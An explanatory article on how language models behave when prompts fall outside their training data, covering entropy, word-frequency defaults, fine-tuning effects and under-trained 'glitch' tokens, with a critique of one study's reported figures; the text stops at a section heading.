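# How language models behave when a prompt falls outside what they learned: incoherent text, its causes and the evidence

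## Background: how a language model writes, and what counts as unfamiliar

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns every word or word-piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it picks a piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Developers build a language model by training a neural network, a mathematical function that can have many billions of adjustable numbers, on text from the web, books and other sources. A model trained only to predict text is a *base model*. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on *chat models*, which their makers have trained further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant.

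People often say that a language model's output turns messy and random when the prompt, the text a user supplies, has little in common with the training data. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a strong version of this claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that training covers "a tiny, tiny, tiny subset of all possible prompts", and that a prompt unlike any of those will make the system "just spew complete nonsense". His examples were a string of random characters and an English question with a few words replaced by their translations in another language. Fridman objected that the system isn't meant to handle random characters, and asked what fraction of the prompts people actually write would break it. LeCun gave no figure, but said the list of rare questions is too long for any training to cover.

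Other critics claim less. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), writes that neural networks generalize within their training distribution but that their generalizations "tend to break down outside that distribution". Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, that models struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. Neither predicts gibberish, and a model can fail a task in perfect English. An older belief about neural networks in general is that they behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs and are often wrong with high confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe this as conventional wisdom and dispute it. In their experiments, predictions drifted towards a constant, cautious guess. High confidence is also hard to reconcile with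 randomness, because a confident model puts nearly all its probability on one word. Which of these failures to expect depends on how a model produces text.

### The writing loop

A program called the tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The network then processes the *context*, which is the prompt and whatever the model has written so far.

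Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, divide the computation that follows into two parts. The bulk of the network turns the context into a single list of numbers, a vector $h$. A last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ and so produces one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary: $z = Wh$. A function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

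$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is the *next-token distribution*.

Suppose that the vocabulary had only four tokens and that the context was "The cat sat on the". With invented scores, the numbers come out like this:

| Token | Score | Probability | Minus log of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0.657 | 0.42 |
| floor | 2 | 0.242 | 1.42 |
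| couch | 1 | 0.089 | 2.42 |
| of | −1 | 0.012 | 4.42 |

The program now draws a token at random according to these probabilities. About two times in three it writes "mat". About once in 83 draws it writes "of", and the text reads "The cat sat on the of". Softmax gives every token some probability, however low its score, so a bad continuation is always possible. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of low-scoring tokens, which together form the *tail* of the distribution. Many programs adjust the probabilities before the draw, using a *temperature* setting to flatten or sharpen them, or *truncation* to remove the tail.

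The program adds the drawn token to the context. If the token is "mat", the network computes a new distribution for "The cat sat on the mat", and the program draws again. This repeats until the program draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The basic loop never deletes a token, so if the program draws "of" instead, the next prediction has to continue from "of".

The network is an ordinary function that returns the same probabilities for the same context, apart from small numerical differences. Randomness enters only when the next token is drawn from those probabilities, and how much it matters depends on how the network has spread the probability across the possible tokens.

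### Measuring the spread

*Entropy* measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. The four probabilities in the table give 0.89 nats. Zucchet and colleagues use the exponential of the entropy as an effective number of choices, which is easier to picture. Here $\exp(0.89) \approx 2.4$, as if the program were choosing among two or three equally likely tokens. Four equal probabilities would give 1.39 nats and exactly four choices. A flat distribution over 50,000 tokens would have an entropy of 10.8 nats, and text drawn from it would consist of tokens picked uniformly at random.

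Entropy describes only the model's own probabilities. To compare them with real text one needs the *log loss*, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

The table's last column holds the terms of this average. The loss is 0.42 if the real text continues with "mat" and 4.42 if it continues with "of". Training adjusts the network's numbers, over an enormous amount of text, to lower this average. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the loss grows without limit as the probability of the observed word approaches zero. Training therefore favours leaving a little probability on almost every word.

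A model's entropy equals its average log loss when its probabilities match how often each token really comes next. If real texts continued the cat sentence in exactly the table's proportions, the average loss would be 0.89, the same as the entropy. If all four tokens were equally common instead, the loss would rise to 2.17 while the entropy stayed at 0.89, and the model would be overconfident. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) bases its definition of a well-calibrated text generator on this equality. According to the paper, text looks incoherent when entropy is too high and becomes repetitive when it is too low. The claim about messy output therefore holds only if unfamiliar prompts raise the entropy beyond what the situation warrants.

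### Two reasons for high entropy

Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name". After "My name is", thousands of names could follow, so a good model should spread its probability over them. The choice is even wider after "The" at the start of a document. When Hewitt and colleagues kept only the most likely words needed to cover a set share of GPT-2's probability there, more than ten thousand remained, which is not a defect because so many words could reasonably follow.

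A model can also spread its probability over many continuations because it lacks a fact. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, but "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one, so a model that spreads its probability there is missing knowledge. Statisticians call uncertainty inherent in the text *aleatoric* and uncertainty due to missing knowledge *epistemic*. More data and a larger model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but nothing can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

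The next-token distribution does not show which kind it contains. A model might give forty first names 2.5 per cent each after "My name is", and forty countries 2.5 per cent each after the sentence about Vänern. Both distributions have an entropy of 3.7 nats. Any of the names makes a good sentence, but a country drawn at random makes a false one 39 times in 40. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) likewise notes that entropy, used as a warning signal, cannot separate the two kinds because it does not depend on what the tokens mean.

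Ahdritz and colleagues looked for signs of the difference between ignorance and variety in the model's internal activity. Since nobody has the true probabilities of English text, they used a much larger model's probabilities instead. They classed a small model's uncertainty as ignorance if the large model was nearly certain, and as variety in the text if the large model was also uncertain. The tokens classed as ignorance were mostly dates, people's names and technical vocabulary, where one would expect gaps in knowledge. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the class from the small model's internal activity alone. On Wikipedia text, given one token of each class, it ranked the pair correctly more than nine times in ten. To prevent the classifier from relying on the small model's entropy, they also trained classifiers on tokens from narrow bands of entropy. The small model's internal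 activity therefore contains some information about the distinction, even though its output probabilities don't show it. The labels are rough, because the large model also has gaps, and anything that neither model had learned counts as variety.

The two causes are also hard to separate. Zucchet and colleagues proved, for a simplified last layer, that a context with $k$ equally good next tokens takes up roughly $k$ times as much storage capacity as a context with one, and needs more training steps to fit. So where many words fit, the model's probabilities are also more likely to be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues had assumed the reverse, that models estimate high-entropy distributions better, since a model has seen a vast number of examples of what follows "The". They called this probably their most tenuous assumption. Both could be right about different cases, because the proof varies the number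 of good tokens with all else equal, while "The" is one of the most frequent contexts in English.

### Why "outside the training data" is hard to pin down

*Distribution shift* occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Kang and colleagues trained small image classifiers on upright handwritten digits, then rotated the digits further and further, so the shift could be measured in degrees. There is no similarly simple measure of shift for a model trained on much of the web.

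Nearly every prompt is unfamiliar if that means its exact wording never occurred in training. Even a prompt of two ordinary sentences is almost certainly new. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared ordinary test text from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the training portion of the same collection, and found that 6 per cent of the word pairs and 31 per cent of the triples were new. With far larger training sets, the sequences that match are only a few words longer. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) compared text written by open models with their full training data, and looked only at sequences of four to six tokens, because nearly all shorter ones had occurred in training and nearly all longer ones had not.

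An n-gram model, the standard design before neural networks, counts how often each word followed the previous few words in its training text. When those previous words never occurred together, it has no counts and must fall back on a cruder estimate. Hewitt and colleagues built one that looked at the four preceding words and fell back on a flat distribution over the vocabulary. Its text included strings like "uncle cowork Carssoild Gareth focused". LeCun's description fits that model very well. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a neural network instead learns a function that yields a distribution even for sequences it never met. In the simplest case, given by Hewitt and colleagues, it can learn that "home" may appear where "house" did.

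Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, found that models complete a word sequence with lower loss the more often it occurred in training. But if a user writes "A dravel is a hollow glass ball the size of a plum. I drop a dravel on a stone floor. What happens?", a current chat model will answer that it breaks. Although the word and the question are new, the model can use what it has learned about definitions, glass and falling.

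Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *At the Edge of Understanding* that truly unfamiliar data is hard to define for models trained so broadly, so they built a case where they could be sure the data was unfamiliar. They trained a small network, letter by letter, on children's stories that another model had written without spelling mistakes, then gave it stories with typos. When every word had a typo, a tool for identifying separate active features inside the network detected nearly 30 per cent more features than on clean text, many of them spurious.

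They also put typos into MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and gave it to larger models. With errors in 5 per cent of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. GPT-4o mini's fell from 82.1 to 74.9 per cent, and to 68.8 per cent when three words in four had a typo. These are real losses, but all the scores stayed well above the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing. Typos are also a mild shift for such models, because the web is full of them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, similarly reports that language models withstand mild shifts but can degrade abruptly under a severe one, such as a change to another language or to highly specialized jargon.

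LeCun is right that training covers a tiny share of possible prompts, but it does not follow that the rest produce nonsense. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected to this step in his argument, saying that a text can be formally out of distribution and still be coherent and true. It is more useful to ask whether *learned structure* applies to a prompt, meaning whether the regularities the model learned from its training data still work on that input.

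For some tasks, researchers can check this directly. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked a model questions such as whether an item costs between two given amounts. Using familiar versions of the questions, they located the part of the network's activity that represents the comparison. They then changed an irrelevant detail, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the model err more often. To test whether the model still used the same mechanism on a changed prompt, they copied the value of that part into runs on familiar prompts and observed whether the answers followed it. When they did, the model's answer to the changed prompt was more likely to be right. On unfamiliar inputs, this check separated right from wrong answers better than earlier methods, by an average of 13.84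 per cent on a standard score. It only works for tasks whose mechanism someone has already found, which excludes most chatbot prompts.

### What can come out

When the structure a model has learned does not apply to a prompt, incoherent text is one of several possible results. The table lists the main ones, with invented example replies to the question "Where is Vänern?"

| Outcome | Meaning | Invented reply |
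|---|---|---|
| Word salad | Words that do not form meaningful sentences | "Gasket of under the seventeen parliament, spoon blue and." |
| Repetition loop | The same passage again without end | "Vänern is a lake. Vänern is a lake. Vänern is a lake. Vänern is" |
| Bland default text | Common phrases that would fit almost any question | "It is a beautiful place with much to offer visitors." |
| Fabrication | Fluent, plausible and false content | "Vänern is a harbour town in northern Finland, founded in 1621." |
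| Admission of ignorance | A statement that the model cannot answer | "I don't know where Vänern is." |
| Success | A correct and fitting answer | "Vänern is a lake in south-western Sweden." |

Fabrication is what most writers call hallucination, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible falsehoods". It is easy to confuse with randomness because the details may change from one attempt to the next. For example, a model may place the Swedish lake Vänern in Finland on one run and in Norway on the next. Each reply is still a well-formed sentence, and a reader who saw only one would notice nothing odd.

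*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of methods for deleting chosen knowledge from a trained model, reports most of these outcomes side by side. The researchers used a different method to make each of several versions of a Llama chat model unlearn the Challenger space shuttle disaster, then asked which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answered L. One altered version repeated "Answer" over and over, another rambled about the first and fourth letters, a third stated in a coherent sentence that the letter was C, and one still answered L. On a question about a different deleted topic, one version replied that it could not verify the information. These methods damage a model on purpose, so the results do not indicate how often each outcome occurs in ordinary use. They do show that versions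 of the same model can respond differently to the same question, depending on how later training changed them.

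## What a model predicts when the prompt tells it little

Researchers can check whether a model's predictions are "random" by examining the next-token distribution before a token is drawn. If a prompt contains nothing the model can use, the distribution might become flat, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely, and text drawn from it would be noise. The distribution might instead match overall word frequencies, with "the" near the top and rare words far below, which would produce a jumble of mostly common words. Or it might stay sharply peaked on a few tokens that have little to do with the prompt, in which case the text would hardly vary.

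### How n-gram models fall back

When an n-gram model has no counts for the preceding words, it usually follows a rule that engineers call *back-off*: it drops the most distant word and looks up what followed the rest. For a model that looks at two preceding words, $a$ and $b$, the probability of a next word $w$ is

$$p(w \mid a, b) = \begin{cases} p^{*}(w \mid a, b) & \text{if } a\,b\,w \text{ occurred in training} \\ \alpha(a,b)\; p(w \mid b) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

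Here $p^{*}$ is the share of occurrences of $a\,b$ in the training text that were followed by $w$, lowered slightly to leave some probability for words that never followed $a\,b$. The factor $\alpha$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The same rule defines $p(w \mid b)$, which falls back to $p(w)$, the frequency of $w$ in the training text.

Suppose the context ends in "marzipan cat", a pair that never occurred in training. The model ignores "marzipan" and predicts whatever usually follows "cat". It uses plain word frequencies only if "cat" is new as well. The n-gram model that wrote "uncle cowork Carssoild" lacked these intermediate steps, which helps explain why its text was so bad.

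A neural network has no back-off rule, so if it falls back to something simpler, it does so as a by-product of training. Miceli Barone, Birch and Sennrich (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Recurrent Decoders with Random Network Distillation*, point out that neural language models, unlike the older statistical ones, can use all the preceding text to predict the next word. This lets them learn subtle long-distance correlations, which tend not to hold in unfamiliar kinds of text.

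Log loss gives a reason to expect a model to predict word frequencies when the prompt tells it little. Suppose a model had to give the same distribution $p$ in every context. If token $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the training text, the model's average log loss is $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Word frequencies are therefore the model's *default prediction*, the best guess it could make if it had to ignore its input.

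*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues, 2022) compared the output of translation models with word frequencies over the course of training. Early on, before the models had learned much grammar or meaning, their output closely matched the word frequencies whatever the context. A fully trained model might do the same when a prompt is strange enough.

### Default predictions in trained networks

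The broadest evidence that trained networks return to a default comes from image classifiers. Besides rotated digits, Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets with three loss functions, using both convolutional networks, a standard design for images, and transformers, the design behind most current language models. To score how strange each set of unfamiliar inputs was, they trained a small separate model to tell those inputs from the training data. The score was that model's average confidence, which would be 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. The stranger the inputs, the closer the main network's predictions came to its default prediction.

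A classifier's default prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. Some of the networks predicted a number with a margin of error, and that margin grew on strange inputs. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that all outputs shrink towards zero.

Kang and colleagues traced the effect to a weakening signal inside the network. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and adds a list of constants, the *biases*. After training, the weights respond strongly only to the narrow range of patterns that training inputs produce. An unfamiliar input produces patterns that overlap less with that range, so its signal weakens from layer to layer. The biases do not depend on the input, so they keep their full size and come to dominate the output. When Kang and colleagues calculated the network's output with the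 signal at a late layer set to zero, it closely matched the default.

The same split exists in a language model whose last layer adds constants $b$ to the scores. As Meister and colleagues note, softmax then gives

$$p_i \propto e^{(Wh)_i} \cdot e^{b_i}$$

which is the product of a distribution that depends on the context and one that does not. The table below applies this to "The cat sat on the", the example from the previous section. It divides each score into a part that comes from the context and a constant part that favours common words, then shrinks the context part. All the scores are invented.

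| Token | Context part | Constant part | Probability, full context | Probability, context halved | Probability, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 3 | 0 | 0.657 | 0.455 | 0.175 |
| floor | 2 | 0 | 0.242 | 0.276 | 0.175 |
| couch | 1 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.167 | 0.175 |
| of | −2 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.102 | 0.475 |
| **Entropy (nats)** | | | 0.89 | 1.25 | 1.27 |

As the context's influence weakens, the entropy rises and the probability of the ungrammatical "of" increases from about 1 to 48 per cent. If a real language model behaved like this, strange prompts would produce incoherent strings of common words.

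The evidence that real language models do this is weaker. Only one of the eight datasets consisted of text, a set of Amazon product reviews, and Kang and colleagues trained their network to classify those reviews rather than to generate text. The unfamiliar reviews came from different users, and to amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the ones that the network had misclassified. Networks tend to make less confident predictions when they are wrong, so this selection could account for some of the drift towards the default.

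Predictions also failed to drift toward the default in two of the image experiments. One experiment altered handwritten digits in the direction that would most increase the classifier's error. The classifier's internal signals became stronger, and its predictions moved away from the default. The other added random specks to photographs of faces, which had a similar effect on a network that estimated age. Its estimates rose with the amount of noise, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. So a strange input can still contain something that a network responds to strongly, and the network then gives a definite wrong answer.

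Some networks give ever more extreme outputs as inputs move away from the training data. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on the curve $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. At $x = 200$, where the true value is 40,000, a network using GELU, an activation function common in language models, returned about 1,100. It had continued the curve as a nearly straight line, so its error grows without limit as $x$ increases.

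Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference from the image results to limits on a network's output. Their own networks took a single number as input and had no limit on their output. Softmax can only return probabilities, and many networks also rescale their internal signals to a fixed size. If such a network also takes high-dimensional input, its output for a very distant input tends to depend on little but the constants. Language models have all these features, so they should converge too. However, softmax does not guarantee caution, because it can produce either the default or a probability of 0.99 on a wrong token.

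It is unclear how strange an input must be before such arguments apply. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) built a warning system for transformers that make predictions from tables of data. The system relies on predictions becoming uncertain when new rows differ from the examples in the model's context. The researchers measured this effect on ten datasets and found it in nine. But their proof covers only extreme shifts, and the condition it requires held on none of the ten.

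### Word frequencies inside language models

Miceli Barone and colleagues tested the idea on small *recurrent* models, an older design of text generator that summarises everything read so far in one list of numbers, the state. As the model reads a sentence, the state starts small and grows, while the entropy starts high and falls. The researchers added a detector for unfamiliar states and shrank the state whenever it detected one, which pushes the model towards predicting words by their overall frequency.

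A model trained on the Penn Treebank, a small standard collection of English text, then did better on all eight kinds of unfamiliar text. Its loss on Wikipedia articles, for example, fell from 7.22 to 7.09 nats per token. The network must have been relying too much on a context it could not interpret, because the push would not have helped if it had already fallen back far enough on its own. The push had mixed effects on models trained on Wikipedia, making them worse on some kinds of text.

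Larger text generators contain constants like those in Kang and colleagues' explanation. GPT-2 adds a fixed list of numbers to its internal signal just before the last layer. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this list and compared the model's average prediction with the word frequencies in its training data. In the smallest GPT-2, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between the two, rose from 0.14 to 0.83, and predictions became more evenly spread across words. In the two largest versions, it rose only to 0.17. Larger models therefore seem to keep most of their information about word frequencies elsewhere.

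Individual neurons, the small computing units that make up a layer, may partly explain this behavior. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) identified two kinds of neuron that change how confident a prediction is.

*Entropy neurons* act through the step that rescales the internal signal to a fixed size before the last layer. They add to the signal in directions that barely affect any token's score, so after rescaling, less of the signal remains in the directions that do matter, and all the scores shrink together. The distribution becomes flatter, as it would at a higher temperature, while the most likely token usually stays the same. The effect resembles the weak signals that Kang and colleagues found on strange images, but here training has produced neurons for the purpose. In GPT-2, the constants that Kobayashi and colleagues studied are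 added after the rescaling, so they keep their full size. In at least the smallest version of GPT-2, active entropy neurons should therefore also bring predictions closer to word frequencies.

Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons on text that repeats a passage. The repetition makes the next token easy to predict, and one neuron in the smallest GPT-2 keeps the model from giving that token too high a probability. When they fixed the neuron's activation at its average from the first occurrence of the passage, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that chat models have nearly the same entropy neurons as the base models they came from. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that these neurons also suppress copying from the context when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. An active entropy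 neuron therefore does not necessarily mean that a prompt is unfamiliar.

*Token frequency neurons* raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them in a version of Pythia, an open model whose training text is public. They found that predictions with higher entropy tended to be closer to plain word frequencies. This is the most direct evidence here that a language model falls back on word frequencies. But they were studying how models regulate confidence in general, and did not test whether stranger prompts push predictions closer to word frequencies. Predictions also have high entropy in many familiar contexts, such as the start of a sentence.

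Unexpectedly, one of these neurons brought predictions closer to token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency warrants. A model with little information might therefore favour words such as "the" more than their frequency alone would suggest.

### How fine-tuning changes the default

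A base model defaults to word frequencies because it learns from text of every kind. Chat models go through *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller set of examples, which can give them a different default. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 7B to answer exam and trivia questions. They rated how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the base model had done on it.

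The researchers hypothesised that a model cannot easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning, because it has no useful knowledge to connect them to, but that it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to have. To test this, they fine-tuned two models on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in the first model's training data, and were always B or C in the second's. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25 per cent for each letter, and the second's approached 50 per cent each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

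The default can also be a refusal. In another experiment, the models received a reward of 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options therefore scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average. When declining to answer also scored −3, guessing was the better choice, and the models guessed at random more often on unfamiliar questions. When declining scored 0, they declined more often on those questions.

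On trivia questions, the researchers got a similar result by replacing the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned another model on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random. That model declined to answer familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often. So the number of refusals in the data mattered less than which questions they were paired with.

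In all these experiments, the models defaulted to an answer of the usual form. They still replied with a letter when they could no longer identify the correct one. Given an open question, a model with this kind of default may fabricate an answer rather than produce incoherent text.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues write that models give nonsensical responses when a prompt differs from the fine-tuning data in type, not just in the knowledge it requires. They did not test this statement, which is closer to LeCun's claim. They also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar, and that they fine-tuned each model for a specific task.

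### The Randomness Floor

A more direct test is to give a model a meaningless prompt and record its next-token distributions. Hryszko (2026), in *The Randomness Floor*, did this as part of a study of 31,200 generations from seven models. The study measures how far a distribution is from flat with a quantity called *entropic deviation* (ED):

$$\mathrm{ED} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln V}$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $V$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. ED is 0 for a flat distribution and 1 when a single token has all the probability. The meaningless prompts included empty strings, random characters and nonsense syllables such as "bla mup ziq fon". Each generation ran to about 500 tokens, and Hryszko averaged the ED over all of them.

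For the three largest transformers, all chat models, the average was about 0.30 on meaningless prompts and 0.34 on ordinary ones, such as news articles and code. The average was lowest after random characters, at 0.27. Hryszko concludes that most of the structure in the predictions comes from the trained weights and little from the prompt.

Hryszko suggests comparing these values with the ED of word frequencies but does not do so. The comparison is easy to make. Under Zipf's law, a well-known regularity of language, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. According to *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025), the tokens of language models typically follow a similar pattern. For 150,000 tokens, Zipf's law gives an entropy of 8.2 nats and an ED of

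$$1 - \frac{8.2}{11.9} \approx 0.31$$

This is almost exactly the measured value, and seems to show that models given a meaningless prompt fall back to plain word frequencies.

However, these numbers imply implausibly high entropies. With vocabularies of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, an ED of 0.30 means 8.2 to 8.7 nats per token. The 0.34 for ordinary prompts still means about 8 nats, equivalent to choosing among some 3,000 equally likely tokens at every step. Text drawn that way would be unreadable. In Kobayashi and colleagues' results, GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, has a loss of only 2.4 to 3.0 nats on human-written text. Chat models should be even more certain when they write their own replies. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that entropy in five chat models was significantly lower in the assistant's turns than in the user's.

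The spread of the values is also suspicious. For the transformers, Hryszko reports an average standard deviation of 0.44 within a generation. Values between 0 and 1 with a mean of $m$ can have a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$, which is 0.46 for a mean of 0.30. The standard deviation reaches that limit only if every value is 0 or 1.

Given this mean and standard deviation, at most about a fifth of the positions can have an ED between 0.1 and 0.9. The predictions at the rest must be almost flat or almost certain. This follows because the average of $\mathrm{ED}(1-\mathrm{ED})$ over all positions equals $m(1-m)$ minus the square of the standard deviation, here $0.21 - 0.194 = 0.016$, while $\mathrm{ED}(1-\mathrm{ED})$ is at least 0.09 at any position in that range. A model that had fallen back to word frequencies would instead have an ED near 0.31 at every position.

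Changing the temperature also hardly affected the transformers. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.3 should noticeably flatten a distribution unless it is already flat or has nearly all its probability on one token.

A trained language model has no obvious reason to treat more than 100,000 tokens as equally likely at two positions out of three. A measurement fault is a more plausible explanation, although this is inferred from the published averages. If the software returned blank scores at 68 per cent of positions, softmax would turn them into flat distributions with an ED of 0. The remaining positions could plausibly have an ED of about 0.94 (an entropy of 0.7 nats) in a confident chat model. The overall mean would then be 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.44, as reported. Hryszko has released the code and data, so others can check this. For now, the 0.30 figure is not good evidence that transformers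 fall back to word frequencies.

The results for Mamba2, a small base model that is not a transformer, look more normal. Its standard deviation was 0.15, and its ED on ordinary prompts fell from 0.80 to 0.44 as the temperature rose. Converted to nats and averaged over the temperatures, its entropy was about 3.6 on ordinary prompts, 5.0 on random characters or nonsense syllables, and 3.2 on an empty prompt. Nonsense made the model less certain, but its predictions remained far more concentrated than plain word frequencies, which would give about 7.6 nats over its 50,000 tokens under Zipf's law. These are averages over long generations, in which the model soon had its own output to continue from as well as the prompt.

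## Words, text lengths and languages barely seen in training

In a few cases, researchers know exactly what a model's training lacked. A token may never have appeared in the training text, or a text may be longer than any the model was trained on. These cases are a better test of whether unfamiliar prompts lead to incoherent output than prompts that merely look odd. With random characters, for example, it is hard to tell how much of the prompt the model has seen before.

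### Tokens that training left out

Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from a different and smaller collection of text. The most common method, *byte-pair encoding*, starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbours in the collection into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. A string that is common enough in the collection therefore gets its own token. If that string hardly appears in the model's training text, its token is an *under-trained token*, also called a *glitch token* because of its effects.

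The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found it under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, two later models whose developers reused GPT-2's tokenizer but trained on other text. Their test did not flag it in GPT-2 itself. A single document can create such tokens. Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German words in the vocabulary of StarCoder2, a model for computer code, to one file of solutions to a word game. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), 44 per cent of the under-trained tokens in a version of StarCoder2 are variable names or parts of them.

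Merging also leaves intermediate tokens in the vocabulary. Before byte-pair encoding made a token for the username "TheNitromeFan", it made one for "TheNitrome". The tokenizer hardly ever uses the shorter token, because "Fan" nearly always follows "TheNitrome" in text.

The network reads each token as a row of numbers from an input table, the token's *embedding*. If a token never appears in the training text, its row keeps its random starting values. Many developers apply *weight decay*, which pulls the network's numbers slightly towards zero at every training step, so the row may instead shrink almost to zero. Either way, the row contains no information about the token.

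The last layer also has a row $w_i$ for each token, and training does change this one. In the plainest form of training, each prediction changes the row by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $h$ the network's internal vector, $p_i$ the probability it gave to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that token really came next and 0 otherwise. For an absent token $y_i$ is always 0, so every step pushes its row away from $h$. All absent tokens move in much the same direction, and their scores become so low that the model almost never writes them.

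Land and Bartolo used both traces to find under-trained tokens. If a model has separate input and output tables, they looked for input rows close to zero. If one table serves both purposes, they averaged the rows of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders, to get a reference $u$. They then looked for rows pointing in nearly the same direction, which have a small *cosine distance*:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{w_i \cdot u}{\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert}$$

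Land and Bartolo shortlisted the most suspicious 2 per cent of tokens and tested them with prompts that would lead a model to repeat any ordinary token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1 per cent. On OLMo, an open model with public training text, the rankings closely matched how often each token occurred in that text. When they tested nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which had been on the shortlist.

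| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Origin of the tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | Built on the model's own training text |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 14 | Shared with GPT-NeoX, same training text |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | Shared with GPT-NeoX, other training text |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | Taken from GPT-2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer |
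| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer |

Under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 per cent of the vocabulary. Pythia and OLMo are about the same size and share a tokenizer, but OLMo, which was trained on text that the tokenizer was not built for, has more than ten times as many under-trained tokens.

Further training can teach a model to use unfamiliar tokens, but slowly. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, has 99 tokens that its developers deliberately left unused. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B, one of the smaller versions, on logic puzzles written with these tokens. The model needed about 5,000 steps to reach the accuracy it reached in under 500 when the puzzles used English adjectives or single letters.

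### What models write when they meet one

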